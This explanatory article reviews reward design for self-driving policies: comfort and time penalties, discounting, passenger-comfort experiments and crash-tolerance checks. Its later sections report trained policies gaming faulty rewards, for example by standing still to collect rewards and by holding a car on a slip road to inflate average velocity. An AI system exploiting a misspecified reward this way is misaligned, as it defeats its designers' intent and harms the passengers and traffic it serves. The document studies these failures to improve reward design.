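The penalty needed to keep the car within the 3 m/s² threshold depends on A, the hardest acceleration the car can produce. Exceeding the threshold at the very start saves (A − 3)/3 seconds of travel for each second of harsh driving, and exceeding it later saves less. The penalty per second of harsh driving must therefore be at least w_T × (A − 3)/3, where w_T is the penalty per second of travel. For a car that can reach 6 m/s², this minimum equals w_T. With a smaller penalty, the car would use its full 6 m/s² when pulling away and again when stopping.

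Above that minimum, the comfort weight has no further effect. Doubling it leaves the trip at 14.1 seconds, and so does halving the time weight. An engineer who wanted a gentler ride would have to lower the threshold. The available actions also affect the trip time. The policy that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu cannot choose 3 m/s², so its best drive on this trip would hold the next lower setting, 2.67 m/s², and take 15.0 seconds.

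A penalty proportional to acceleration, rather than to its square, discourages high speeds but not harsh acceleration or braking. If the car speeds up once and slows down once, the penalty adds up to the weight times twice the top speed, however abruptly the car changes speed.

### When standing still scores best

So far the car has had to make the trip. Suppose it can also stay parked at no cost, and earns w_p points for each metre it travels. Under the squared-acceleration penalty, the best drive's acceleration penalty is one third of its time penalty, which makes the total (4/3) × w_T × T. The car gains by setting off only if

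w_p × D > (4/3) × w_T × T

With w_T = 1, w_p = 0.1 and a peak acceleration of 2 m/s², a 150 m trip earns a reward of 15 points and a penalty of 28.3, so the best policy is to stay parked. The reward grows in proportion to distance but the penalty grows only with the square root of distance, so a long enough trip is worthwhile. The break-even distance is about 533 m, where both are 53.3 points. If the engineer raises the comfort weight enough to halve the peak acceleration, the break-even distance doubles to about 1,067 m, and the car stays parked for any shorter trip.

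Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe an earlier reward that penalized collisions and leaving the road but had no progress term. Under that reward, a policy that never moved would be optimal in traffic that reacts to the car. The policy trained with it learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers, and because the other cars in its simulator replayed recorded routes and would hit a stationary vehicle.

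A policy can also get stuck at a standstill when driving would score higher. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on a popular reward from the Roach system, which gives separate rewards for position, orientation and speed. When they quadrupled the experience in each training update, the policy stopped driving on many routes, since it could collect the position and orientation rewards while stationary. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a comparison policy trained with sparse collision penalties also became nearly stationary. Changing the weights may not fix this problem, because it comes partly from how training searches for a better policy.

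The usual remedy is to penalize waiting. Suppose the time penalty of 1 point per second also applies while the car is parked, and stops only when the car arrives. In a 60-second episode, staying parked loses 60 points, while the 150 m trip loses a net 13.3, so the car goes. The penalty has to stop on arrival because otherwise it would total 60 points at any speed, and the best drive would spread the trip over the whole minute.

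Some designers penalize idling separately. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a coefficient of 3.5 for unnecessary idling, against a base penalty of 5 for a collision. A penalty for waiting can be too small or too large. Knox and colleagues analysed a reward for crossing junctions that subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, so 200 seconds of waiting incurs the same penalty as a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues raise the same concern about a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle.

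Designers can check for such cases before training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), they can derive limits on the weights analytically for simple outcomes such as crashing, idling and succeeding, but hand-set weights transfer poorly between tasks.

Multiplying the terms also avoids the problem. Jaeger and colleagues reward the share of the route completed in each step, multiplied by factors for comfort and other soft constraints. They keep the comfort factor above zero because an untrained policy cannot yet drive smoothly and would otherwise earn nothing. Uncomfortable progress therefore still earns more than standing still.

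### Step length and discounting

Suppose the squared-acceleration penalty applies in full at every simulator step, as Gigaflow's comfort penalty does, while the time penalty accrues per second. Shortening the steps from 0.3 s to 0.1 s then triples the effective comfort weight, which lowers the car's peak acceleration from 2 m/s² to 1.15 m/s² and lengthens its 150 m trip from 21.2 to 27.9 seconds. The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also mixes per-second and per-step terms, since it multiplies the lane-centring term by the step length but applies the comfort penalty per step.

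The discount factor also needs adjusting when the step length changes. A factor of 0.99 per step gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is 10 seconds with steps of 0.1 s and 30 seconds with steps of 0.3 s. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of rocket-style engines, therefore fixes the horizon in physical time and calculates the discount factor from it.

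In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) set the discount per second and raise it to the power of the step length, so a discount of 0.5 per second becomes about 0.98 per 30-millisecond step. They also multiply each reward by the step length. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) uses the same two corrections.

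Jaeger and colleagues include no reward for arriving sooner and rely on discounting to make the car hurry, much as Gigaflow does. But the effect of a delay then depends on how far away the destination is. With an arrival bonus of 100 points and a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s, a one-second delay reduces the discounted bonus by 3.5 points when the car is 10 seconds away and by about 0.5 points when it is 30 seconds away. Discounting also limits the total penalty for waiting. In the junction reward, a factor of 0.99 per step would reduce the penalty for waiting forever to 1 point, far less than the 10 points for a collision.

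Discounting also makes braking harsher than acceleration, because the braking comes later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s, a penalty at the end of the 21.2-second trip counts for 12% as much as the same penalty at the start. If the car still has to cover 150 m in that time, the drive with the lowest discounted squared-acceleration penalty never accelerates harder than 1.0 m/s², but brakes at 4.0 m/s² at the end. Without discounting, both figures would be 2.0 m/s². Gigaflow's much milder factor of 0.999 per 0.3 s would make the final braking only about 5% harder than the initial acceleration.

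## What do passengers want, and do acceleration and jerk measure it?

In the simple 150 m trip, a car facing a threshold penalty accelerated at exactly the threshold, so the designer's choice of threshold determines much of how the ride feels. Gigaflow's 3 m/s² is a good choice only if passengers begin to mind at about that level. In one experiment, they began to mind at a much lower acceleration. The same experiment casts doubt on whether jerk, which many reward functions penalize, measures discomfort. Some of what passengers dislike cannot be detected from the car's motion at all.

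### How much acceleration feels bad?

De Winkel and colleagues tested 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a moving platform. Participants kept their eyes closed through 136 short pulses of forward, backward or sideways motion, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of 1 to 15 m/s³. After each pulse, they rated its discomfort relative to a practice pulse set at 100. At the end, they said which numbers on their own scale meant "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on, so the researchers could convert all the ratings to the same seven labels.

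| Rating | Forwards | Backwards, as in braking | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 m/s² | up to 0.18 m/s² | up to 0.03 m/s² |
| Very good | up to 0.56 | up to 0.46 | up to 0.31 |
| Good | up to 0.89 | up to 0.79 | up to 0.64 |
| So-so | up to 1.23 | up to 1.13 | up to 0.98 |
| Bad | up to 1.89 | up to 1.79 | up to 1.64 |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 | up to 2.02 | up to 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

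(These limits apply to smooth pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. The platform never exceeded 2 m/s², so the highest limits are slight extrapolations.)

Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants. Across the group, an extra 1 m/s² made the rating about 2.3 points worse on the seven-point scale. On this evidence, braking at just under 3 m/s², which Gigaflow's comfort term does not penalize, gives a terrible ride. Lowering the threshold to 1.23 m/s², the top of the "so-so" range for forward motion, would lengthen the 150 m trip from 14.1 to 22.1 seconds.

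The labels are probably too severe for a real car. In the researchers' recordings of city driving, 1% of accelerations exceeded 2.2 m/s², and ordinary drivers are unlikely to give their passengers a terrible ride that often. Participants in the simulator could not see or predict the pulses, and some said the unpredictability itself was uncomfortable. The platform could travel only half a metre from its centre, so each pulse pushed the participant one way and then back the other within about 2.5 seconds. By contrast, braking from 35 mph to a standstill at 3 m/s² pushes a passenger in one direction for 5.2 seconds.

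Carlowitz, Madigan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, drove 41 people around a test track in a real automated car, which braked for crosswalks and blind intersections at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, though this doesn't show that they found them comfortable. On the simulator's scale, 2.5 m/s² would count as terrible, so people may tolerate harder braking in a real car when they can see the reason for it. Together the two experiments suggest that passengers begin to object somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.5 m/s², a wide range for a designer who has to pick one number.

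In the simulator, sideways accelerations also felt worse than forward ones of the same size. In a 2024 thesis, Peng found that several measures of a car's sideways and rotational motion were associated with comfort ratings, but only one measure of its forward motion was. A reward that penalizes only longitudinal jerk would miss most of these measures. Gigaflow uses the same 3 m/s² limit for sideways and forward acceleration.

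Designers often allow harder braking than acceleration. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), for instance, limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 4 m/s², and penalizes acceleration more heavily. The simulator ratings suggest slightly less tolerance for braking, with limits 0.1 m/s² lower for backward motion than for forward motion. Twelve participants found backward motion less comfortable than forward motion, and six found it more comfortable. Drivers brake harder than they accelerate, but this may be because they sometimes have to, so it does not show that their passengers mind braking less.

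### Is jerk worth penalizing?

The same reinforcement-learning paper justifies its jerk penalty by citing a strong linear correlation, reported in 2023, between jerk and perceived ride quality. De Winkel and colleagues also expected discomfort to rise with jerk, but found that it fell slightly on average. Each extra 1 m/s³ of jerk improved the rating by about 0.05 points, so going from 1 to 15 m/s³ improved it by roughly 0.7 points. Reducing acceleration by a third of 1 m/s² improved it by more than that.

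These findings may be compatible. In ordinary traffic, a driver who brakes hard usually also brakes abruptly, so jerk and acceleration rise together. Jerk would then correlate with discomfort even if passengers disliked only the acceleration. The simulator experiment varied the two separately, so it is better evidence about how jerk affects comfort.

But the experiment could not separate jerk from duration, because at the same peak acceleration, a pulse with higher jerk is shorter. A smooth pulse that peaks at 1 m/s² lasts 1.6 seconds if its peak jerk is 4 m/s³ and 0.4 seconds if its peak jerk is 15 m/s³. Some participants said that the sharpest pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick.

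Increasing jerk does little to shorten a stop if peak braking stays the same. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s builds up to 2 m/s² of braking at a constant jerk, then releases the brakes at the same rate. With a jerk of 2 m/s³ the stop takes 6 seconds, and raising the jerk to 10 m/s³ shortens it by only 13%, to 5.2 seconds. Passengers would feel more abrupt braking with almost none of the relief of a shorter pulse. The experiment also left out near-instant accelerations, as in abrupt braking, and the researchers do not rule out that higher jerks make discomfort worse. A penalty on very high jerk is still reasonable, but there is less support for treating jerk as the main measure of comfort.

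*Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) bases its comfort score on longitudinal and lateral jerk. Its formula differentiates acceleration measured relative to the road, so part of the result comes from the car's rotation. A car that takes a bend of 50 m radius at a steady 10 m/s has a constant lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², which a passenger feels only as a steady sideways push, but the formula gives it 0.4 m/s³ of longitudinal jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculate jerk from the change in each acceleration as measured in the car, which gives zero for this bend.

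Jerk thresholds also depend on how the recordings are filtered. In measurements on Swedish trains that de Winkel and colleagues cite, 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a lateral acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³. Applying different filters to the same measurements lowered the acceleration threshold to 0.52 m/s² and nearly tripled the jerk threshold, to 1.18 m/s³. An engineer who uses a published jerk limit therefore also needs to process recordings the way the researchers did.

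### Where comfort limits come from

A comfort envelope is a set of upper limits on acceleration and jerk within which a ride counts as acceptable. One widely reused envelope is the Occupant's Preference Metric, from Bae and colleagues' *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (2020). It sets separate limits for speeding up, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk, and changing these five numbers changes the car's driving style.

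Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe three profiles for the metric, each of which fits entirely inside the next:

- **Public transport:** limits from data on freestanding passengers, who lose their posture when the vehicle moves too sharply.
- **Normal:** thresholds for people who are sitting down.
- **Aggressive:** the extremes that researchers have observed in human driving.

These profiles are based on different things. The public-transport profile is based on whether passengers can keep their balance, which isn't a concern for someone wearing a seat belt. Other research on Swedish trains found that people tolerated the least acceleration and jerk when walking, more when standing and the most when sitting. The aggressive profile describes how some drivers drive, and their passengers may have disliked it. Only the normal profile comes from what seated people find acceptable, but Bae and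 colleagues took its limits from earlier studies and didn't ask passengers to rate the car's driving.

In the older survey that de Winkel and colleagues discuss, the range for steady acceleration on public transport is 1.1 to 1.5 m/s², and jerks above 2.94 m/s³ are considered unlikely to be acceptable. Gigaflow's limits are at least twice as high for acceleration and 70% higher for jerk. ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, is also looser than the survey, allowing 2 to 4 m/s² of acceleration, 3.5 to 5 m/s² of braking and 2.5 to 5 m/s³ of jerk as braking builds up, depending on the car's speed. De Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values.

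Tighter limits make trips longer. A passenger might well accept some extra time for a calmer ride, but the profiles don't show how much. Whether designers turn an envelope into a penalty or a hard limit, they depend on numbers derived for a particular kind of passenger.

### Vibration and motion sickness

Engineers have a much older way of measuring ride comfort, set out in ISO 2631-1, an international standard on whole-body vibration. The method filters the acceleration at the seat to give more weight to the frequencies at which people are thought to be most sensitive. It then calculates the root mean square of the filtered signal, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values. The method suits continuous shaking, such as that from a rough road or a running engine.

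The standard's vibration measure suits braking and turning less well. In the simulator study, it explained only 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while a model built from peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape explained 75%. The gap is partly because de Winkel and colleagues fitted their model to the same ratings, but a model of how strongly the inner ear perceives motion explained 64% with a single input. The vibration measure predicted more discomfort at higher frequencies, whereas participants reported less.

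People are most susceptible to motion sickness when acceleration rises and falls slowly, once every two to ten seconds (0.1 to 0.5 Hz). Stop-and-go traffic and winding roads produce this kind of motion. The usual explanation is that the inner ear senses movement that the person does not see or did not expect. Unlike a driver, a passenger looking down at a phone does not see the road or have warning of the car's next movement. ISO 2631-1 covers motion sickness with a separate procedure, designed mainly for vertical motion such as a ship's.

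Penalties on jerk are small for slow surging. Suppose a car following another speeds up and slows down between 9.2 and 10.8 m/s (roughly 21 and 24 mph) once every five seconds. Its acceleration peaks at 1 m/s² and its jerk at 1.26 m/s³, both within Gigaflow's comfort limits, so it could continue for an hour without a penalty. If the acceleration reversed ten times as fast with the same peak, at 2 Hz, the jerk would reach 12.6 m/s³. A penalty on squared jerk would be 100 times as large for this fast shaking, although the slow surging is more likely to make someone sick.

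A penalty on squared acceleration would treat both motions equally. That is better but still incomplete, because sickness builds up over many minutes, and the harm from each surge depends on how many came before it. A reward function that uses only the current state, the action and the next state cannot account for this unless the state includes some running total of past motion. The reward would also have to penalize the build-up as it happens, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty for nausea ten minutes from now has practically no influence on how the car drives now.

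Even mild motion sickness matters to passengers who want to use their travel time. De Winkel and colleagues cite research linking it to poorer performance on mental tasks, a heavier workload, fatigue and lethargy. A robotaxi passenger who hoped to read for half an hour may care more about feeling slightly sick than about one firm stop at a yellow light.

### What the car's motion leaves out

Two cars approach a stationary lorry at the same speed. Both brake at 2 m/s² and build up the braking equally gradually, but one starts braking four metres later and stops one metre from the lorry instead of five. Their accelerations and jerks are identical, so any comfort term based only on these gives both stops the same score. A passenger watching the lorry get closer would probably rate the later stop as less comfortable. De Winkel and colleagues' participants had their eyes closed, so fear from seeing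 an obstacle get close could not affect their ratings.

Seeing the reason for braking can also make it more acceptable. At the crosswalk, Carlowitz and colleagues varied how long the pedestrian was visible before the car had to react. Passengers accepted braking at 3.5 m/s² more readily when the pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. A fixed comfort limit would penalize that stop as much as an equally hard stop for no visible reason. At the blind intersection, however, the deceleration rate influenced comfort ratings more than whether another vehicle was approaching.

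A car can pass close to an object without accelerating at all. If it drives in a straight line at a constant speed with its mirror 20 cm from a wall, it gets a perfect comfort score on acceleration and jerk. Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes jerk and acceleration as easy to measure. The right sideways gap is harder because it depends on the shape of the road and on what is alongside, such as a concrete wall. Some of the company's trained staff log uncomfortable moments on a tablet during test rides, and its engineers also use biometric measurements. Staff who ride in these cars for a living may not notice the same things as a first-time customer, but they can record moments when the ride was uncomfortable even though the car moved smoothly.

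Unexplained hesitation scores even better, because a car waiting at an empty junction has no acceleration or jerk. Its passenger may still be confused, then embarrassed when the driver behind starts honking. The time penalty discourages the wait, but it is the same whether the car spends ten seconds waiting for a pedestrian to cross or ten seconds waiting for no apparent reason, and most passengers would find the second more annoying.

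How much a delay matters also depends on the passenger's schedule. Someone with a train to catch loses little by arriving five minutes before departure instead of ten, but a great deal by arriving one minute after it. For that passenger, the gentlest ride might be the worst option if it makes them miss the train. A constant time penalty weights every extra minute equally, and a reward that includes only speed and acceleration leaves out the deadline.

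Designers could add terms for some of these things, such as the distance to other objects or the time remaining before a collision. Many driving rewards include such terms for safety, but a safe gap may still be too small to be comfortable. Separate comfort terms for gaps and late braking would need their own measurements of what passengers like and their own weights.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

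One way around these problems would be to copy each owner's driving, on the assumption that people drive as they would like to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption with 15 students. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in cars that replayed four driving styles: the student's own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognize.

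Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tasks, and overall the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving. The style they preferred correlated strongly (0.86) with the one they believed was theirs, but that belief correlated only weakly (0.40) with how they had driven.

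The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached quickly from behind, and stopping at a traffic light before turning left. In an easier lane change, several students had left more room in their own driving than the defensive car did, but they still preferred the defensive car. One of them watched a replay of their own driving and said that it left more room than they would have.

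Basu and colleagues measured defensiveness mainly by following distance, how early the driver braked, and speed at junctions. Acceleration and jerk were not part of the score, and the simulator did not move. The students were therefore reacting to what they saw, such as gaps and approach speeds, which a comfort term based on acceleration and jerk leaves out. The study was small, and nearly all its participants were under 25. They could choose among only four styles, so the study does not show how much more defensive the ideal style would be.

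*Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, a larger and later study from Florida Atlantic University, supports the same conclusion. Most of the 352 people surveyed wanted a self-driving car to behave like a less aggressive version of themselves. Those who trusted AI and self-driving cars expected something closer to their own driving. If trust explains this difference, preferences could shift as people get used to the cars, and a comfort setting that suits a first ride might later feel slow. The survey cannot confirm this because it asked people what they expected.

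Peng compared a defensive and an aggressive style, both modelled on human driving, with a more robotic one. Passengers found both human-like styles more comfortable and natural than the robotic one. Thrill-seekers and thrill-avoiders both rated the defensive style the most comfortable, especially on difficult roads. Matching a passenger's own driving in measures such as speed seemed to help, but matching their lateral jerk might make the ride worse. People may want a car to drive at their usual speed without copying their steering corrections.

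### Differences between people and between trips

Average discomfort ratings can hide opposite preferences about jerk. In de Winkel and colleagues' experiment, higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants, increased it for six and had no clear effect on the other five. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the differences. A reward function with a single jerk weight would therefore make the ride less comfortable for some passengers, and an engineer could not use these traits to predict which ones.

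The car's perceived personality and the rider's own may both affect how safe the rider feels. In research at the University of Michigan, riders gave safety scores 8.9% to 13.8% higher when they believed the car was agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable. Riders who scored highly on these traits themselves felt least safe in a car that seemed to lack them. Riders base these judgements on the car's behaviour as a whole, so a sum of accelerations is unlikely to reproduce them.

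The same person may also want different things on different days. Someone travelling to an airport might accept firm braking that they would dislike on the way home with a sleeping child. The variation Basu and colleagues found between driving tasks suggests that preferences can change even within a trip. Reward conditioning can change a car's style for each passenger or journey, but someone still has to choose the settings.

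### When one passenger's comfort delays everyone else

The first car in a queue at a traffic light sets the pace for the others. If it pulls away at 2 m/s², it covers the first 20 m in 4.5 seconds. At 1 m/s² it needs 6.3 seconds, and at 0.5 m/s² it needs 8.9. Accelerating more slowly gives its passenger a gentler start but delays everyone in the queue by a few seconds, and some of the cars behind may miss the green light.

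Le Vine, Zolfaghari and Polak simulated this effect in 2015 at an ordinary four-way city junction. According to New Atlas' *The pros and cons of a driverless future*, a quarter of the vehicles were driverless. In some scenarios the driverless cars accelerated and braked as gently as light rail, and in others as gently as high-speed rail. The researchers modelled 16 scenarios, varying settings such as following distances and the length of the yellow light, and ran each one 100 times for a simulated hour.

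In every scenario, traffic was worse than with human drivers alone. With light-rail smoothness, delays rose by 4% to 50% and the number of cars getting through the junction fell by 4% to 21%. With high-speed-rail smoothness, delays rose by 36% to nearly 2,000% and capacity fell by 18% to 53%. The most extreme delays probably occurred because cars arrived faster than the junction could clear them, so the queue kept growing.

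The rail limits make this a severe test, because train passengers walk about and stand in the aisles, whereas people in cars sit and wear seat belts. A car can therefore be comfortable without moving as gently as a train. The simulation also left out lorries and pedestrians. But the basic conflict does not depend on those details, because any car that pulls away more slowly than the drivers behind it would like leaves them less time to get through on green.

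Most driving rewards do not count the time that people behind a car lose when it starts gently. Even in Gigaflow, where all the cars share one policy, the reward scores each car on its own drive, so a car at the front of a queue is penalized only for its own delay. Raising the comfort weight encourages gentler starts without adding a penalty for the delay to the people behind.

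## How do rewards for progress and comfort go wrong?

A designer can find some faults in a driving reward by reading the formula. Gigaflow's, for instance, has no term for the delay to the cars behind. Finding others takes arithmetic, such as comparing the score for a drive that ends in a crash with the score for never setting off. The hardest faults to find appear only after training, when a capable policy has learned a way of driving that scores well for reasons nobody foresaw.

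### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues did this arithmetic for published rewards in a study that first appeared in 2021 and came out in a journal in 2023. From 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, they reconstructed ten in detail, mostly with help from the original researchers, and applied eight checks. In the journal version, failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

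| Check | What it looks for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for the outcome | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Order of preference | A clearly worse drive with a higher score | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits that raise a trained policy's score | One mild case |
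| 5. Missing terms | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the score | 10 of 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights tuned until the policy looked right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, step length or stopping rules | 9 of 10 papers |

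(The second and third checks cover nine rewards because the tenth belongs to a simulation in which the car apparently cannot crash.)

### A crash can score higher than staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards. One of those seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

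The reward published with the CARLA simulator can score a crash higher than staying parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for a collision that destroys the car. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a 1 km route, a car would score 501 for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. Another reward gave the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracted 100 points for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car would earn 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds.

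Under the CARLA reward, a policy still scores higher by avoiding crashes, even though the crash penalty is low. Avoiding a crash halfway through the trip gains about 500 points, nearly all of them from the distance the car goes on to cover. The incentive therefore shrinks as the trip goes on, and destroying the car ten metres from the destination loses only about 12 points.

### How many crashes would the reward accept?

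The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If *p* is the share of trips that end safely, the indifference point is where

p × (score for arriving) + (1 − p) × (score for crashing) = score for staying parked

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per km, subtracts 20 for a crash and gives 0 to a parked car. On a 10 km trip, arriving scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15. Three safe trips and two of these crashes total zero points over 40 km, so the car breaks even at one crash every 20 km. Driving scores more than staying parked only if the policy crashes less often than that.

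In this setup, each kilometre earns one point, so the crash penalty equals the number of kilometres a policy must average per crash to break even. A penalty of 1,000 would put the break-even point at one crash per 1,000 km. If the penalty were below 5, even a policy that crashed halfway through every 10 km trip would score more than a parked car.

Penalizing a car for staying parked raises the crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking. If staying parked subtracts 10 points, a safe trip scores 20 points more than staying parked, and a crash scores only 5 points less. Driving would then break even with staying parked at four crashes for every safe trip, or one crash every 7.5 km. A penalty for idling may be necessary to get the car moving, but the crash penalty has to rise with it.

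For example, the strictest of the nine rewards has a collision penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), with *v* in metres per second, or about 2,300 points at its policy's average speed of 1.35 m/s. But each trip is only about 40 m long, and a successful trip loses 31 points, while staying put until the two-minute limit loses 120. About 25 safe trips therefore offset one crash, so the reward breaks even at roughly one crash per kilometre. The only other reward to pass the second check, the junction-crossing reward that subtracts 10 points for a collision, breaks even at about five safe crossings per crash.

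Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would score better by driving than by parking. That implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. They assumed that alcohol multiplied the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would crash about once every 75,000 km. In the one-point-per-kilometre example, the crash penalty would have to be 75,000 points to require even the sober teenager's level of safety.

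Such a large penalty could stop a policy from learning. An untrained policy that crashed every kilometre would score far higher by staying parked, and would then never get the practice it needed to improve. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a milder version of this problem in an earlier reward it uses for comparison. That reward focused on smoothness and produced comfortable driving, but large safety penalties dominated it and often made the car too cautious.

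Knox and colleagues reply that the true penalty for a crash should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the policy improves. Reward conditioning might also help, because it trains one policy under lenient and strict penalties at the same time.

Newer rewards would also fail the third check. At Gigaflow's test settings, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 4 points and reaching a goal earns 1, so on those two terms alone, four goals offset one crash. Under the Tartu reward, a crash at the same speed is offset by eight waypoints, which a car at the speed limit passes in 40 seconds. Yet Gigaflow's policy did well on CARLA's test routes. Even when the crash penalty is small, a drive without a crash still scores higher, so a policy that can avoid crashes without losing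 much other reward will learn to do so.

The leniency matters more when avoiding a risk takes time or makes the ride less comfortable. Under Gigaflow's reward, one second of braking above 3 m/s² subtracts 0.17 points, about 4% of the penalty for a 10 m/s collision. If only those two penalties are counted, the braking raises the expected reward only when it lowers the chance of that collision by at least about 4 percentage points. The threshold is lower if a crash also ends the drive, because the car then misses the rewards for its remaining goals. Even so, most passengers would surely accept a second of hard braking to avoid a much smaller risk.

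### Missing and misleading terms

Knox and colleagues judged that each of the ten rewards left out at least one outcome that matters in driving. Only one penalized acceleration and none penalized jerk. A reward for progress that omits comfort encourages hard acceleration and braking whenever they save time.

Newer rewards usually include a comfort term, but this term can also encourage the wrong driving. The one reward in the survey that penalized acceleration subtracted 0.1 points for every tenth of a second the car spent accelerating or braking, however hard. Under this rule, a car that could choose how hard to brake would lose 3 points if it slowed from 3 m/s to a stop at 1 m/s², which takes three seconds, but only 1 point if it braked at 3 m/s², which takes one second. The comfort term would therefore favour the harsher stop.

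Progress terms can be misleading too. A reward for route covered gives the same score to a service that stops halfway on every trip and one that completes half its trips. Knox and colleagues suspect that an unfinished trip is generally worth least when it ends far from both the start and the destination, so its value would not rise steadily with distance. The value also depends on the errand, because a passenger who needs urgent medicine loses more by not arriving than one who wanted a snack. A bonus for arriving would favour the service that completes half its trips, but the designer would still have to guess how large the bonus should be.

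Shaping rewards encourage habits that usually go with good driving, even in situations where those habits make the driving worse. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Trade-offs between outcomes that people care about in themselves are less worrying. A correctly weighted penalty for fuel would hardly ever stop a car from accelerating out of danger, because avoiding a crash matters far more than saving fuel.

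Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes, perhaps because designers had noticed them during trial and error and changed the reward. The mild case in the table was a simulated racing car that kept to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, even when another path would have been faster. But trial and error only tests a reward on the policies that the designer trains. The researchers suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer, so it may exploit loopholes that earlier ones did not.

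### When a more capable policy does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable policies exploit a faulty reward more. They trained policies on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, then scored the policies on a true reward they had never received. The largest neural networks were between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

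Four of the faulty rewards were for traffic tasks, in which the policy controlled a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short commutes and low acceleration.

| Fault in the traffic reward | Type of fault | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weight | Yes |
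| Average velocity instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes |
| Velocity measured only near a merge | Wrong scope | Yes |

The average-velocity reward produced the clearest failure. Small networks learned to merge an automated car onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average velocity rose because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those trying to join. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination. The behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

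Too small a penalty for acceleration did no damage in the table's experiment, but this does not show that too small a comfort weight is harmless. Acceleration stood for carbon emissions, and the true reward combined it with commute time in a single score that did not include how the ride felt. The results therefore cannot show how passengers would have rated the driving. The same kind of error did cause harm with lane changes, which shows that the effect of a wrong weight depends on what the policy can gain from it.

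Another of the four tasks, a video game about flying a plane along a river, is closer to passenger comfort. The true reward favoured surviving and moving smoothly, and the faulty reward gave smoothness too little weight. Larger networks did no harm here, but longer training did. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell while the faulty one kept rising, so a check early in training would not have revealed the problem.

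Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a smaller policy that people had checked. For the average-velocity reward, two of the three detectors did little better than chance. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, they picked out the problematic one 53% and 55% of the time, while the third did so 71% of the time.

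### Higher scores and rougher plans

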